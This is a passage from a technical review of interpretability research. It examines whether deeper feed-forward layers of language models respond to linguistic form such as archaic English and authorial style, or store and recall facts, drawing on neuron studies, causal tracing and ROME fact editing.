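Some of the clearest examples of neurons that respond to a particular variety of English are in the first layer. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Six of the attention heads in its first layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text, and what they attend to depends only weakly on which words it contains. Their combined output is therefore close to a weighted average of the preceding words. Gibson used this to calculate, mostly from the model's weights, how much each word in the vocabulary would raise or lower each neuron's activation. He found hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to general properties of the surrounding text.

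Neuron 704 distinguishes British and other Commonwealth English from American English. "Favour", "colour" and "whilst" raise its activation, while "favor", "color" and "mom" lower it. These are differences of form, but "London", "BBC" and "NHS" also raise the activation and "Texas" lowers it. Like the neuron for French text and French names, this one seems to respond to both a language variety and the places where people use it. The model needs only one round of attention to make this distinction.

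Early layers can also detect archaic wording. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the internal features of open models, lists a feature labelled "archaic language" in layer 0 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. The feature belongs to a transcoder, a network that imitates feed-forward layers using units meant to be easier to interpret. Another AI model wrote the label, and the page has no trigger examples to check it against. The tokens whose scores the feature lowers most include "Anſ" and "Reſ", which contain the long s of old printed books. The feature may therefore detect old spelling or scanned books more than old-fashioned language. It may also lower the score of what it detects, as the early token detectors in OPT do.

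Similar features appear at many depths. Those below come from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream:

| Feature on Neuronpedia | Position | Machine-written labels, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 6711 | Before the first of 12 layers | The herb "thyme"; or archaic pronouns |
| GPT-2 Small, 21178 | Input to layer 1 | "Thou", "thee" and "thy" |
| GPT-2 Small, 10218 | Input to layer 4 | Phrases such as "Thou shalt" |
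| GPT-2 Small, 24169 | Input to layer 8 | Archaic forms of address |
| Gemma-2B, 843 | Output of layer 0, of 18 | "Thou", "thee" and "thy" in religious or formal text |
| Gemma-2-27B, 25813 | Layer 34, of 46 | Archaic "thou" with verb forms; or second-person pronouns, including "you" |

The feature in the first row can detect only single tokens, because no layer has added context yet. GPT-2 probably splits "thyme" into "thy" and "me", which would explain why one AI model labeled the feature as being about a herb. The feature also raises the score of "thyroid". The labels for the deepest feature also differ, and if the second label is right, that feature is not specific to archaic language.

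The GPT-2 features promote different words at different depths. The feature before the first layer promotes "thy", "thou" and "thee" themselves. The one at layer 8 promotes "self", "selves" and "Majesty", which could complete "thyself", "ourselves" and "your Majesty". This fits a shift from recognising the current word to predicting the next one, but these are a few selected features, not a random sample.

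Archaic words like "thou" are easy to detect because a single token is enough to identify them. "He knew not what to say" is also old-fashioned, but only because of how its words are arranged, since all of them are still in use. If deeper layers have a special role in archaic language, it is more likely to show in sentences like that one.

### The same content in different forms

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares form with content more directly. It uses 688 short texts, written in matched sets that express roughly the same thing in two or three ways. One set contains "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight", and another gives the same observation in highly formal, moderately formal and plain English. The post reports which autoencoder features became active when GPT-2 Small and the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B processed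 these texts.

The author then looked for "specialist" features, which respond strongly to one form of one kind of text and rarely to other kinds. If specialists responded to meaning, "8-3" and "Eight minus three" should have activated many of the same ones. Two forms of the same content shared an average of only 15% of their combined specialists in GPT-2 and 18% in Gemma, and about a third of the pairs shared none.

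Unlike the most selective features, which followed form, the full set of active features followed what the author calls topic. In GPT-2, texts of the same kind but different form had a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, compared with 0.14 for texts of different kinds. In Gemma the figures were 0.83 and 0.70. The features that stand out most may therefore be the ones most likely to respond to form.

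The result is weaker because several of the "topics" (mathematics, Python code, foreign languages, social media posts, formal English and conversational English) are registers, and because some of the forms were very different from each other. For example, "8-3" and "Eight minus three" have no words in common, so a simple digit detector would count as evidence that specialists follow form.

The study also tested whether switching off specialists changed the models' answers. Removing those for formal English had almost no effect in any layer. The prompts in that group mostly asked for facts, such as George Washington's year of birth, at different levels of formality. The models apparently did not need these features to recall the facts, as one would expect if register and factual knowledge are separate. The study covers layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 and layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 of Gemma,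 so it has no early layers for comparison.

### Recognising an author

A model that recognises Dickens might be relying on his style or on information about the book. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, trained language models to name the author of single sentences from 81 novels by 27 authors. The two best models, Llama-3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 XL, were right more than half the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. On novels left out of this training, they still did about 6.5 times better than chance.

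To find out what the models relied on, Hicke and Mimno altered the sentences. Shuffling the words reduced Flan-T5 XL's accuracy below that of a simple classifier that ignores word order. Hiding common function words such as "the" and "she" also lowered accuracy, but hiding the same number of random words lowered it slightly more. Removing capital letters and punctuation made a small difference in identifying authors and almost none in identifying literary genres. The models therefore detect authorial style from both word order and vocabulary, rather than from a few particular words.

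Hicke and Mimno also asked the models to name each sentence's author before this training. Llama-3 was right for 33% of the sentences and for 88% of those by Dickens, presumably because it had memorised many of the books. Flan-T5 XL was right for only one sentence. So a neuron in Llama-3 that responds to Dickens may reflect recall of a particular text. The study does not compare layers. Its analysis of word meanings in context averages the last four layers of Flan-T5's encoder, the part that reads the input.

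### Style at every depth

Studies that compare layers find information about style throughout. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, trained probes on ModernBERT, an encoder model, which processes text but does not generate it. The probes detected features such as word length, punctuation and function-word frequency about equally well at each of the 23 layers tested. The best result, for average word length, was an R² of about 0.58, so the probes captured only part of the variation.

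The same study found that the depth at which a model uses this information depends on how it compares two passages. Kulumba and colleagues studied two versions of ModernBERT that were trained to recognise authors and differed only in how they compared passages. Layer by layer, they replaced the internal states for a passage by the wrong author with those for one by the right author, to find where this changed the model's output. The information was in place by layer 10 in the version that averaged all its token vectors into one before comparing passages, but not until layer 15 or 16 in the version that compared tokens individually. Probes detected nearly the same stylistic information in both versions.

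Other studies differ on which layers represent style best. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), probes distinguished individual users' writing from neutral machine-written versions at every layer, with an AUC that was always above 0.85 and rose with depth. As with Melville and GPT-4, the probes may partly have detected the difference between human and machine writing. *Layered Insights* (2025) reports that the middle layer of a small six-layer model best represented word forms, syntax, discourse and meaning.

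How the layers respond also depends on the kind of style. Blackwell, in *The Pattern Holds*, trained a 28-layer model further on different texts and measured how much its internal vectors changed in layers 16 and 22. Training on the philosophy of Marcus Aurelius changed the vectors about equally in both layers, but training on advertising copy in 12 styles changed them more in layer 22. These results show where further training altered the model, which may not be where the original model handled style.

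An author's style may not have a single representation inside a model. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared two sets of vectors that made a model imitate an author about equally well. The two sets pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and −0.05.

Deep layers are therefore not the only ones that respond to style. The first layer can also respond to archaic English, so finding a deep neuron that does so is weak evidence about what deep feed-forward layers are mainly for. Deep layers may still do more to turn a style into particular words, as Lai and colleagues' counts suggest, but that claim is about neurons' outputs, and testing it requires a fairer comparison between layers.

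## How much does the choice of text decide the answer?

Researchers can find trigger examples only in the text they search, so a neuron that seems to detect archaic English in one corpus may seem to detect something else in another. Old texts also differ from modern ones in much more than their wording. Both problems affect most claims about what deeper layers respond to, including those based on comparing "Bartleby" with its imitation.

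### The same neuron in four corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a 12-layer encoder that Google trained on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. They ran it on four datasets: Wikipedia, the books, questions from Quora, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. For each neuron and dataset, they gathered the sentences that activated the neuron most, and annotators looked for a pattern in each group.

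Each neuron's pattern was often obvious within one dataset but frequently different in the next, and the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Someone with only the Quora questions could have confidently given a neuron a label that did not fit Wikipedia. Quick checks of layers 2 and 7 gave similar results.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in the vector that a BERT layer outputs, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. The problem still applies to feed-forward neurons, because a feed-forward neuron's key is also a direction in the space of vectors, and annotators saw patterns in random directions about as readily as in the BERT neurons. A pattern in a neuron's trigger examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the neuron for that pattern. The students who labelled 160 neurons on Wikipedia text had no random directions for comparison.

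One cause is that BERT tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Whichever direction a researcher picks, the sentences furthest along it are therefore likely to be close together and alike. The same is true of places on a map. Italy's northernmost villages are Alpine and mostly German-speaking, while Britain's are in Shetland. Someone who looked only at the Italian villages might conclude that "north" means "German-speaking".

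The other cause is that common corpora each cover a narrow range of possible English. Quora consists of short questions and the books are full of dialogue, so each corpus sits in a different region of the space and has different sentences at its edge. Annotators also make mistakes and see patterns that aren't there. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that track a concept in all text from those that track it only in one dataset or in a small cluster of similar sentences. Calling something an archaic-language neuron implies that it tracks archaic wording in all text, which trigger examples from one corpus can't establish.

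Some neurons may be less vulnerable to this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one specific next token, and argues that they should behave consistently in any corpus. Its prompts came from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top prompts drew on at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, and it did not examine lower activations. A neuron's value is part of the weights and does not change with the text, so labels based on it depend less on the corpus than labels based on trigger examples.

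### A word list that failed on new text

A pattern found in one sample of text can disappear in another, even when both come from Wikipedia. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) asked when a feed-forward layer needs the function f, without which the layer would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, he replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with the matrix that best approximated it. He then measured, at each token, how much worse the model predicted the next one.

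Balogh checked on 50,000 tokens whether replacing the real layer with the matrix worsened the result more for function words, such as "the", than for content words. The correlation with function-word status was only 0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23, the last. An earlier test had suggested that function words depend on f more than content words do. In that test, he trained a small classifier to choose between the layer and the matrix, and the direction it used correlated with function-word status at 0.18 to 0.62, depending on the layer.

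He also listed 221 tokens whose average cost at layer 12 exceeded 0.05 over at least ten occurrences in the test portion of WikiText-103. He then looked for the same tokens in other text:

| New text | Listed tokens found | Still above 0.05 | Correlation with the original costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 149 | 47 (31.5%) | 0.041 |
| Fiction | 100 | 22 (22.0%) | −0.062 |

In the other Wikipedia articles, the matrix did better on average than the real layer for 26.8% of the tokens he found. The real layer's advantage on "side" fell from 0.42 on Wikipedia to 0.08 in fiction.

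Balogh concludes that the need for f depends on the context and hardly at all on the word. In layer 23, a classifier given only what attention and earlier layers had added did almost as well as one given everything (AUC of 0.605 and 0.609), although neither was much better than guessing. Chance probably explains part of the failure too. At layer 12 the median penalty was 0.003, but for one token in twenty it was 0.45 or more, so one or two high values can push the average of ten occurrences above the threshold. A list of the highest averages will include many such flukes. The list failed almost as badly on Wikipedia as on fiction, so the change of genre was not the main problem.

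### Training text and inspection text

A model's training text determines which distinctions help it predict, and the text researchers use to inspect the model determines which of those distinctions they can see. Geva and colleagues used WikiText-103 for both, so their results do not separate the two effects.

*Beyond Self-Attention* (Pather, 2024) describes a six-layer transformer trained only on Shakespeare's plays, about 1.1 million characters. The model has 10.8 million weights, 66% of them in the feed-forward layers, and its tokens are single characters. It writes lines such as "If thou wilt triumphant be virtue". Archaic English is the norm for this model, so a neuron that was active on all archaic wording would be active all the time and would not help it predict anything. Yet a search of the plays for examples that activate each neuron would turn up "thou" and "hath" for many neurons.

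Pather compared the outputs of whole feed-forward layers. For the prompt "And only l", he searched the plays for ten-character strings that produced nearly the same output in the first layer. He found 94, all ending in "y l", including "r kingly l", "Thursday l" and "all they l". Apart from that ending, they have in common only a Shakespearean look, which everything in the corpus has. The letters that follow these strings in the plays also resemble the model's prediction. The next letter is "i" in 39% of cases, and the model gave it a probability of 44%.

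Pather repeated this for 20,000 prompts, combining the strings that each of the six layers treated as similar. The resulting predictions differed from the model's own by an average Hellinger distance of 0.17, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Three copies of the model trained from different random starting points differed from the original by about 0.11. This suggests that the feed-forward layers largely group contexts by what tends to follow them. But Pather set the similarity thresholds and the weight of each layer by hand, and all the prompts came from the training text. The model's error was 0.93 on that text and 1.51 on held-out text, so it had partly memorised the plays. Pather does not know whether his explanation holds for other models.

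Archaic wording is uncommon in web text, and where it appears, "hath" becomes more likely and "okay" less likely. Learning to distinguish archaic from modern wording therefore helps a model predict web text, but it wouldn't help a model trained only on Shakespeare. So searching for archaic-language neurons in a model trained only on Shakespeare, or only on Wikipedia, would reveal little about GPT-2 or Llama.

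### What else changes when the wording is archaic

Much of the older English online is scripture, drama and verse. A neuron that responds to mentions of God or kings, or to a play's layout of short lines and speakers' names, will be more active on these texts than on modern news. Pather's model also learned to reproduce that layout.

Old texts also contain rare words and spellings. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) found an attention head in layer 1 of the 12-layer GPT-Neo 125M that attends most to the rarest tokens in a paragraph. The paper suggests that the model may use these tokens to look up whether it has memorised the rest of the paragraph. If so, a response to archaic vocabulary could be the first step in reciting a memorised text.

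Models reproduce text much more readily when it is repeated often in their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) grouped training sequences by how often they occurred, from 2 to 900 times. Each doubling in the number of copies raised the share that a model could reproduce by about the same amount. *Memory Dial* (2026) found the same tendency after matching frequent and rare sequences for length. Even without extra pressure to memorise, the model's total error on the continuation was 32.40 for frequent sequences and 36.76 for rare ones.

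Scripture and classic literature are among the texts that people copy most. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) lists an exact quotation from the King James Deuteronomy among its highly memorised passages. *Speak, Memory* (2023) found that GPT-4 filled in missing names more accurately for pre-1928 books whose passages appeared more often on the web. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 had probably memorised 41% of a curated sample of poems.

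The clearest evidence on archaic English comes from Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *GhazalBench*. They gave models one line from a Shakespeare sonnet and asked for the next, using 350 pairs of lines from 50 sonnets and allowing small errors:

| Model | Next lines completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0% |
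| Gemma 3 12B | 0.6% |

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh could not check most of the models' training data, and they note that a model may sometimes reconstruct a line from what it has learned about poetry. Such reconstruction can hardly explain success rates above 90%, since many different lines would fit the metre and the sense.

Neuron studies mostly use smaller models, which recite less, but the problem remains. Before it was trained to follow instructions, Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6% of the lines, compared with 4.6% for the instruction-following version, although the two received different prompts. Models also recognise verses they can't produce. Given a line by the Persian poet Hafez, Gemma 3 12B completed the next line 0.2% of the time, but picked it from three candidates 49.1% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. A neuron might therefore respond to familiar verse in a model that cannot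 recite it.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher measures one neuron's mean activation on four kinds of text. The numbers are invented:

| | Archaic | Modern |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Secular | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A researcher who compares the King James Bible with modern news sees only two activation values, 2.0 for the Bible and 0.2 for the news. The neuron is ten times as active on the archaic text, so it seems to respond to archaic language.

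The other two cells show that this neuron responds mainly to religious subjects. Archaic wording adds 0.2 in religious text and 0.1 in secular text, an average of 0.15. A religious subject adds 1.7 in archaic text and 1.6 in modern text, an average of 1.65. Religion therefore accounts for 1.65 of the original difference of 1.8, or about 92%.

The same error can occur when both corpora mix subjects. If 80% of the archaic texts and 5% of the modern texts are religious, the archaic average is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.66, and the modern average is 0.05 × 1.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.28. The corpora differ by 1.38, although changing only the wording adds at most 0.2. Collecting more text in the same proportions would make the estimate of this misleading difference more precise without correcting the error.

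Even the label "religion neuron" is provisional. The religious texts might often address someone directly, for example, and the neuron might be responding to that instead. A table with only two subjects isn't enough to rule this out.

### Controls that would settle the case

Paraphrase pairs hold the subject matter constant. Bible translations provide thousands of these pairs, and *Finding Answers from the Word of God* (2018) used four public-domain translations: the King James Version of 1611, Young's Literal Translation of 1862, the American Standard Version of 1901 and the World English Bible of 2000. The World English Bible is an updated version of the American Standard, so comparing those two comes closest to changing only the age of the language.

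These translations could also help separate archaic wording from recitation. Young's translation keeps "thou", but people quote it far less often than the King James. A neuron for archaic language should respond to both, whereas one involved in recitation should respond more to the King James. Since every Bible verse is religious, the researcher would also need secular pairs, such as the Shakespeare passages with modern translations that Konen and colleagues used. Newly written archaic sentences about baking or train timetables would be better, because the model can't have memorised them.

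The researcher should also use several corpora and sample texts from the whole range of activations. The top examples alone can mislead, as with the neuron that appeared to respond to just one German word stem. Having annotators examine random directions or randomly chosen neurons would show how often they find an equally convincing pattern by chance.

Finally, the researcher should form the hypothesis on one set of texts and test it on another, for example by predicting the neuron's activation on each new passage before measuring it. Balogh's list failed on new articles from the same encyclopedia, so it is worth checking a second sample from the original source before trying a new genre.

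### Misleading averages in causal tests

Experimenters usually report the average effect of an ablation over a dataset, but a small part of the data can produce that average. Suppose that switching off a neuron lowers the probability of the correct next word by 40 percentage points in 10 famous Bible verses and has no effect on 90 other archaic passages. The average drop is 4 points. An experimenter who reports only the average may conclude that the neuron supports archaic English, when it contributes only to reciting those verses.

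*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a real case from a task where the model must complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One autoencoder feature seemed important for the task as a whole, but it was active only when the repeated name came first, as in this example, and not when the sentence began "When Mary and John".

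Steering experiments have the same problem. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many datasets, adding a vector meant to encourage a behaviour had the opposite effect on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation came from whether the desired answer to a multiple-choice question was labelled A or B. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of writing the prompts used to derive the vectors. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. So a vector that makes a model's writing more Shakespearean on average may still make many individual answers less so.

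*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* recommends reporting the spread of effects alongside the average, which would expose many of these cases. It also warns against testing explanations until one accounts for the variation, since some grouping will fit by chance. An experimenter who wants to compare scripture, drama and private letters should therefore choose those groups before looking at the results.

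## In which layers are facts stored and recalled?

The feed-forward layers that help language models recall facts are not always the deeper ones. In GPT-2 XL, the layers that matter most for recall are in the first half of the model and act while it processes the subject's name. Studies that examine only the position where the model gives its answer find facts in layers much nearer the output.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

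The idea that single neurons in the deeper layers express particular facts comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied a 12-layer version of BERT with 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __".

A neuron's attribution score measures how much it contributed to the answer "Dublin". The researchers raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and calculated how steeply the probability of "Dublin" was rising at each step. The score is the average slope multiplied by the normal activation. A very active neuron can still score close to zero if the answer does not depend on it.

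A neuron might score highly on one sentence only because of the sentence's wording. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with an average of nearly nine differently worded sentences per fact, and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the required share of sentences until the average fact had between two and five neurons, so the final average of 4.13 is largely a result of the method.

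Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect. The first set of neurons therefore contributes to the answer, but it is not the only source of the fact, because the model kept about 71% of the original probability without it.

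Some neurons may represent a type of fact rather than a single fact. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts of different types.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the web. Average activation was 0.485 when the text named both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 when it named only the subject, with random words blanked out. A neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a city would also produce a difference like this.

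Dai and colleagues found most of the knowledge neurons in the topmost layers. This is the best evidence that deeper feed-forward layers store facts, but it comes only from neurons measured at the blank, where the model produces the answer. If an earlier layer retrieves "Dublin" at the word "Ireland" and attention then carries it to the blank, this method misses the retrieval and finds only the neurons that act on the result.

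### Tracing one fact through GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to look for facts at every position in the sentence. The model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, numbered from 0. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

They added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model could no longer identify the building, then restored single states from a normal run. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1% for a similar prompt.

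Restoring a clean state helped mainly at the end of the prompt in the late layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there. The second shows that, when only "The Space Needle" had been corrupted, a single clean state at the end of that name could supply much of what the model needed to answer "Seattle".

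Across 1,000 facts, noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring different states recovered part of the loss:

| What they restored | Position | Strongest effect (layer of 48) | Percentage points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | End of subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Feed-forward outputs, ten layers | End of subject | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
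| Attention outputs, ten layers | End of prompt | Centred on 32 | 8.0 |

Restoring attention outputs at the end of the subject recovered only 1.6 points. Restoring a single feed-forward layer's output usually had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at once. The peak at layer 17 is therefore the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together. The model seems to build up the information over several layers.

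Another test supports the idea that feed-forward layers help recall facts. Meng and colleagues restored a state at the end of the subject but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that position frozen in their corrupted form. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then lost its effect, because the middle feed-forward layers still had to process the subject. Restoring a state in higher layers worked nearly as well as before, because it already contained the result of that processing. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern.

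Some facts did not follow this route. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows", not the end of the name. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was apparently "Madame". The model may have guessed the place from the French title without recalling anything about her, in which case the trace partly reflects a form of address rather than a stored fact.

Layers 13 to 22 are in the first half of GPT-2 XL, whereas the knowledge neurons in BERT were near the output. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in other GPT-style models, though the peak layers varied. Whether facts and linguistic form share layers therefore depends on the model and on whether the researcher looks at the subject or the answer.

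### Rewriting a fact

If the middle feed-forward layers store facts, changing their weights should change what the model treats as true. Meng and colleagues built a method for this called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works as follows:

1. Record how strongly each neuron in one feed-forward layer responds at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random openings. These activations form a vector k.
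2. Search for an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes its predictions after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the neurons' values so that k now produces v, with as little effect as possible on other inputs.

The formula for the last step is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

W is the layer's table of values, with rows and columns swapped. The vector Λ is proportional to the difference between v and the layer's current output. The matrix C, estimated by Meng and colleagues from Wikipedia, records which neurons tend to be active together. Using the inverse of C steers the change away from activation patterns common in other text.

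We can illustrate such an edit, leaving out C, with the toy layer from the first section. At the end of "The capital of France is", its two neurons have activations of 3 and 2, and together they add 2 to the number for France. Suppose we want the layer to add −4 instead, a change of −6, so that the model answers "London". The smallest change to the values splits this between the neurons in proportion to their activations. It subtracts 6 × 3/13, or about 1.38, from neuron 1's value for France and 6 × 2/13, or about 0.92, from neuron 2's. London now scores 6.5 and Paris 2.5.

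The edit worked, but it changed neuron 1, which had favoured neither city, more than neuron 2. Neuron 1 also responds to "Whither goest thou?", so it now promotes London there too. The matrix C is meant to limit such side effects. The example also shows that an edit can succeed without revealing which neuron held the original fact.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. They checked whether the model preferred the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it remained correct about similar subjects:

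| GPT-2 XL | Prefers new answer | Prefers it when reworded | Correct on similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The rewording test matters most for separating form from knowledge. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model answered a quite different prompt by describing him as the inventor of the first vaccine. When the edit was made with a more restricted kind of training, the model placed him in medicine or physics depending on how the prompt was worded, so that edit had changed its response to particular wordings more than the fact itself.

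ROME's edits generalised best at layer 18 of 48, close to the peak found by tracing. Editing attention in the late layers led the model to repeat the new statement without applying it more widely.

Even a ROME edit does not carry over to every wording of a fact. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits, although they express the same association. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's output with that of the restricted training method. They more often found ROME's output consistent with the new fact, but less fluent.

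### From the subject to the answer

Tracing shows where restoring information helps, but not how the model selects one fact about a subject from everything else it has learned. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple".

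They found that the model first collects many associations with the subject. When they applied the logit lens to the last token of "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, it gave words such as "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". To measure this, they counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens for each subject appeared in Wikipedia passages about it, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

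The related words came mostly from early feed-forward layers. Setting these layers' outputs to zero at the end of the subject, ten layers at a time, reduced the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

These associations include more than facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The feed-forward layers apparently gather whatever is associated with a name, and the model still has to select the right answer. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, but Geva and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the whole increase.

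Meanwhile, information from the words that specify the question, such as "is owned by", moves to the last position in the prompt. When Geva and colleagues stopped that position from attending to these words, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject had the largest effect in later layers, where the probability fell by up to 60%.

Attention then usually extracts the answer. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced a vector at the last position with the final answer as its top token. Feed-forward layers did so for 31.3%. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens readable at the subject, so attention selected it from many candidates.

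In about 30% of these extractions, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. Most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45 of 48. The deeper layers may therefore store some factual knowledge in attention heads rather than in feed-forward layers.

The 31.3% also helps explain the results in BERT. Deeper feed-forward layers sometimes promote the answer at the position where the model has to give it. Attribution scores cannot show whether these layers are retrieving the answer or strengthening one that attention has already brought to that position.

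Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who think knowledge neurons may be an oversimplification, found a similar picture with a different method in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. They removed the connections between a model's components one at a time and kept only those whose loss noticeably reduced the probability of the right answer. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, less than 10% of the network kept over 70% of its performance on the facts used to find the connections. The result varied from 100% for capital cities to 20% for the inside colour of fruit.

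In the remaining networks, the lower attention and feed-forward layers were more active than the higher ones. The answer was usually present by the middle or late layers, and the layers after that mostly raised its probability.

### Editing works almost anywhere

ROME's success in the middle layers seemed to confirm that facts were stored there. Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning by tracing 652 facts individually in GPT-J. They found many outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. Some appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

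They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. In most layers, the correlation between the strength of the tracing effect and the success of the edit was close to zero, and at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, it was slightly negative (−0.13). If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the correlation should have been positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

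ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from low scores at the last layer. Nearly all edits at the other layers succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same lack of a relationship with other measures of success, editing methods, models and datasets, so ROME's high scores are unlikely to explain the whole result.

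They also tried to make editing resemble tracing more closely. In one version, they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the original, correct answer despite the noise. The tracing results were then somewhat related to editing success, but choosing an early or middle layer for every fact still worked better than choosing layers based on tracing.

One possible explanation is that an edit does not have to replace the stored fact. In the toy model, a later layer could subtract 6 from the number for France. London would again score 6.5 and Paris 2.5, although neuron 2 would still promote Paris. Yao and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where ROME mainly adds the new information at the layer it edits, and attention in later layers carries it to the end of the prompt.

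Meng and colleagues had also suggested that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 shows that the layer can hold the new fact, but not that it held the old one. Successful edits are then weaker evidence of where a model originally stored a fact, which also weakens the case for BERT's upper layers to the extent that this case relies on edits. The tracing results are unaffected because they come from the model before anyone changes its weights.

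### Newer models

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for facts in GPT-J and in Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 36 layers. They measured how much each neuron's output raised the probability of the answer at the end of the prompt. They called neurons that promoted the answer directly "value neurons" and those that activated the value neurons "query neurons".

In Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues chose layers 25 to 27 as the main query layers and 28 to 32 as the main value layers. The last few layers, however, contributed little when the model completed "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". They conclude that these final layers produce the output rather than store knowledge. This would fit the view that deeper layers handle linguistic form, at least at the end of the network, but the layer-by-layer result comes from a single prompt.

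Removing 27 neurons that promoted the right word lowered accuracy on this prompt to 3.2%, while removing 27 other neurons with high importance scores left it at 59.4%. The most important value neuron, in layer 29, promotes "basketball", "baskets", "Basket", "Baskets" and "ball". These are mostly variants of one word, so the neuron may be helping to turn an answer the model already has into a token. To count as storing a fact about Duncan, it would have to respond to him more than to other basketball players.

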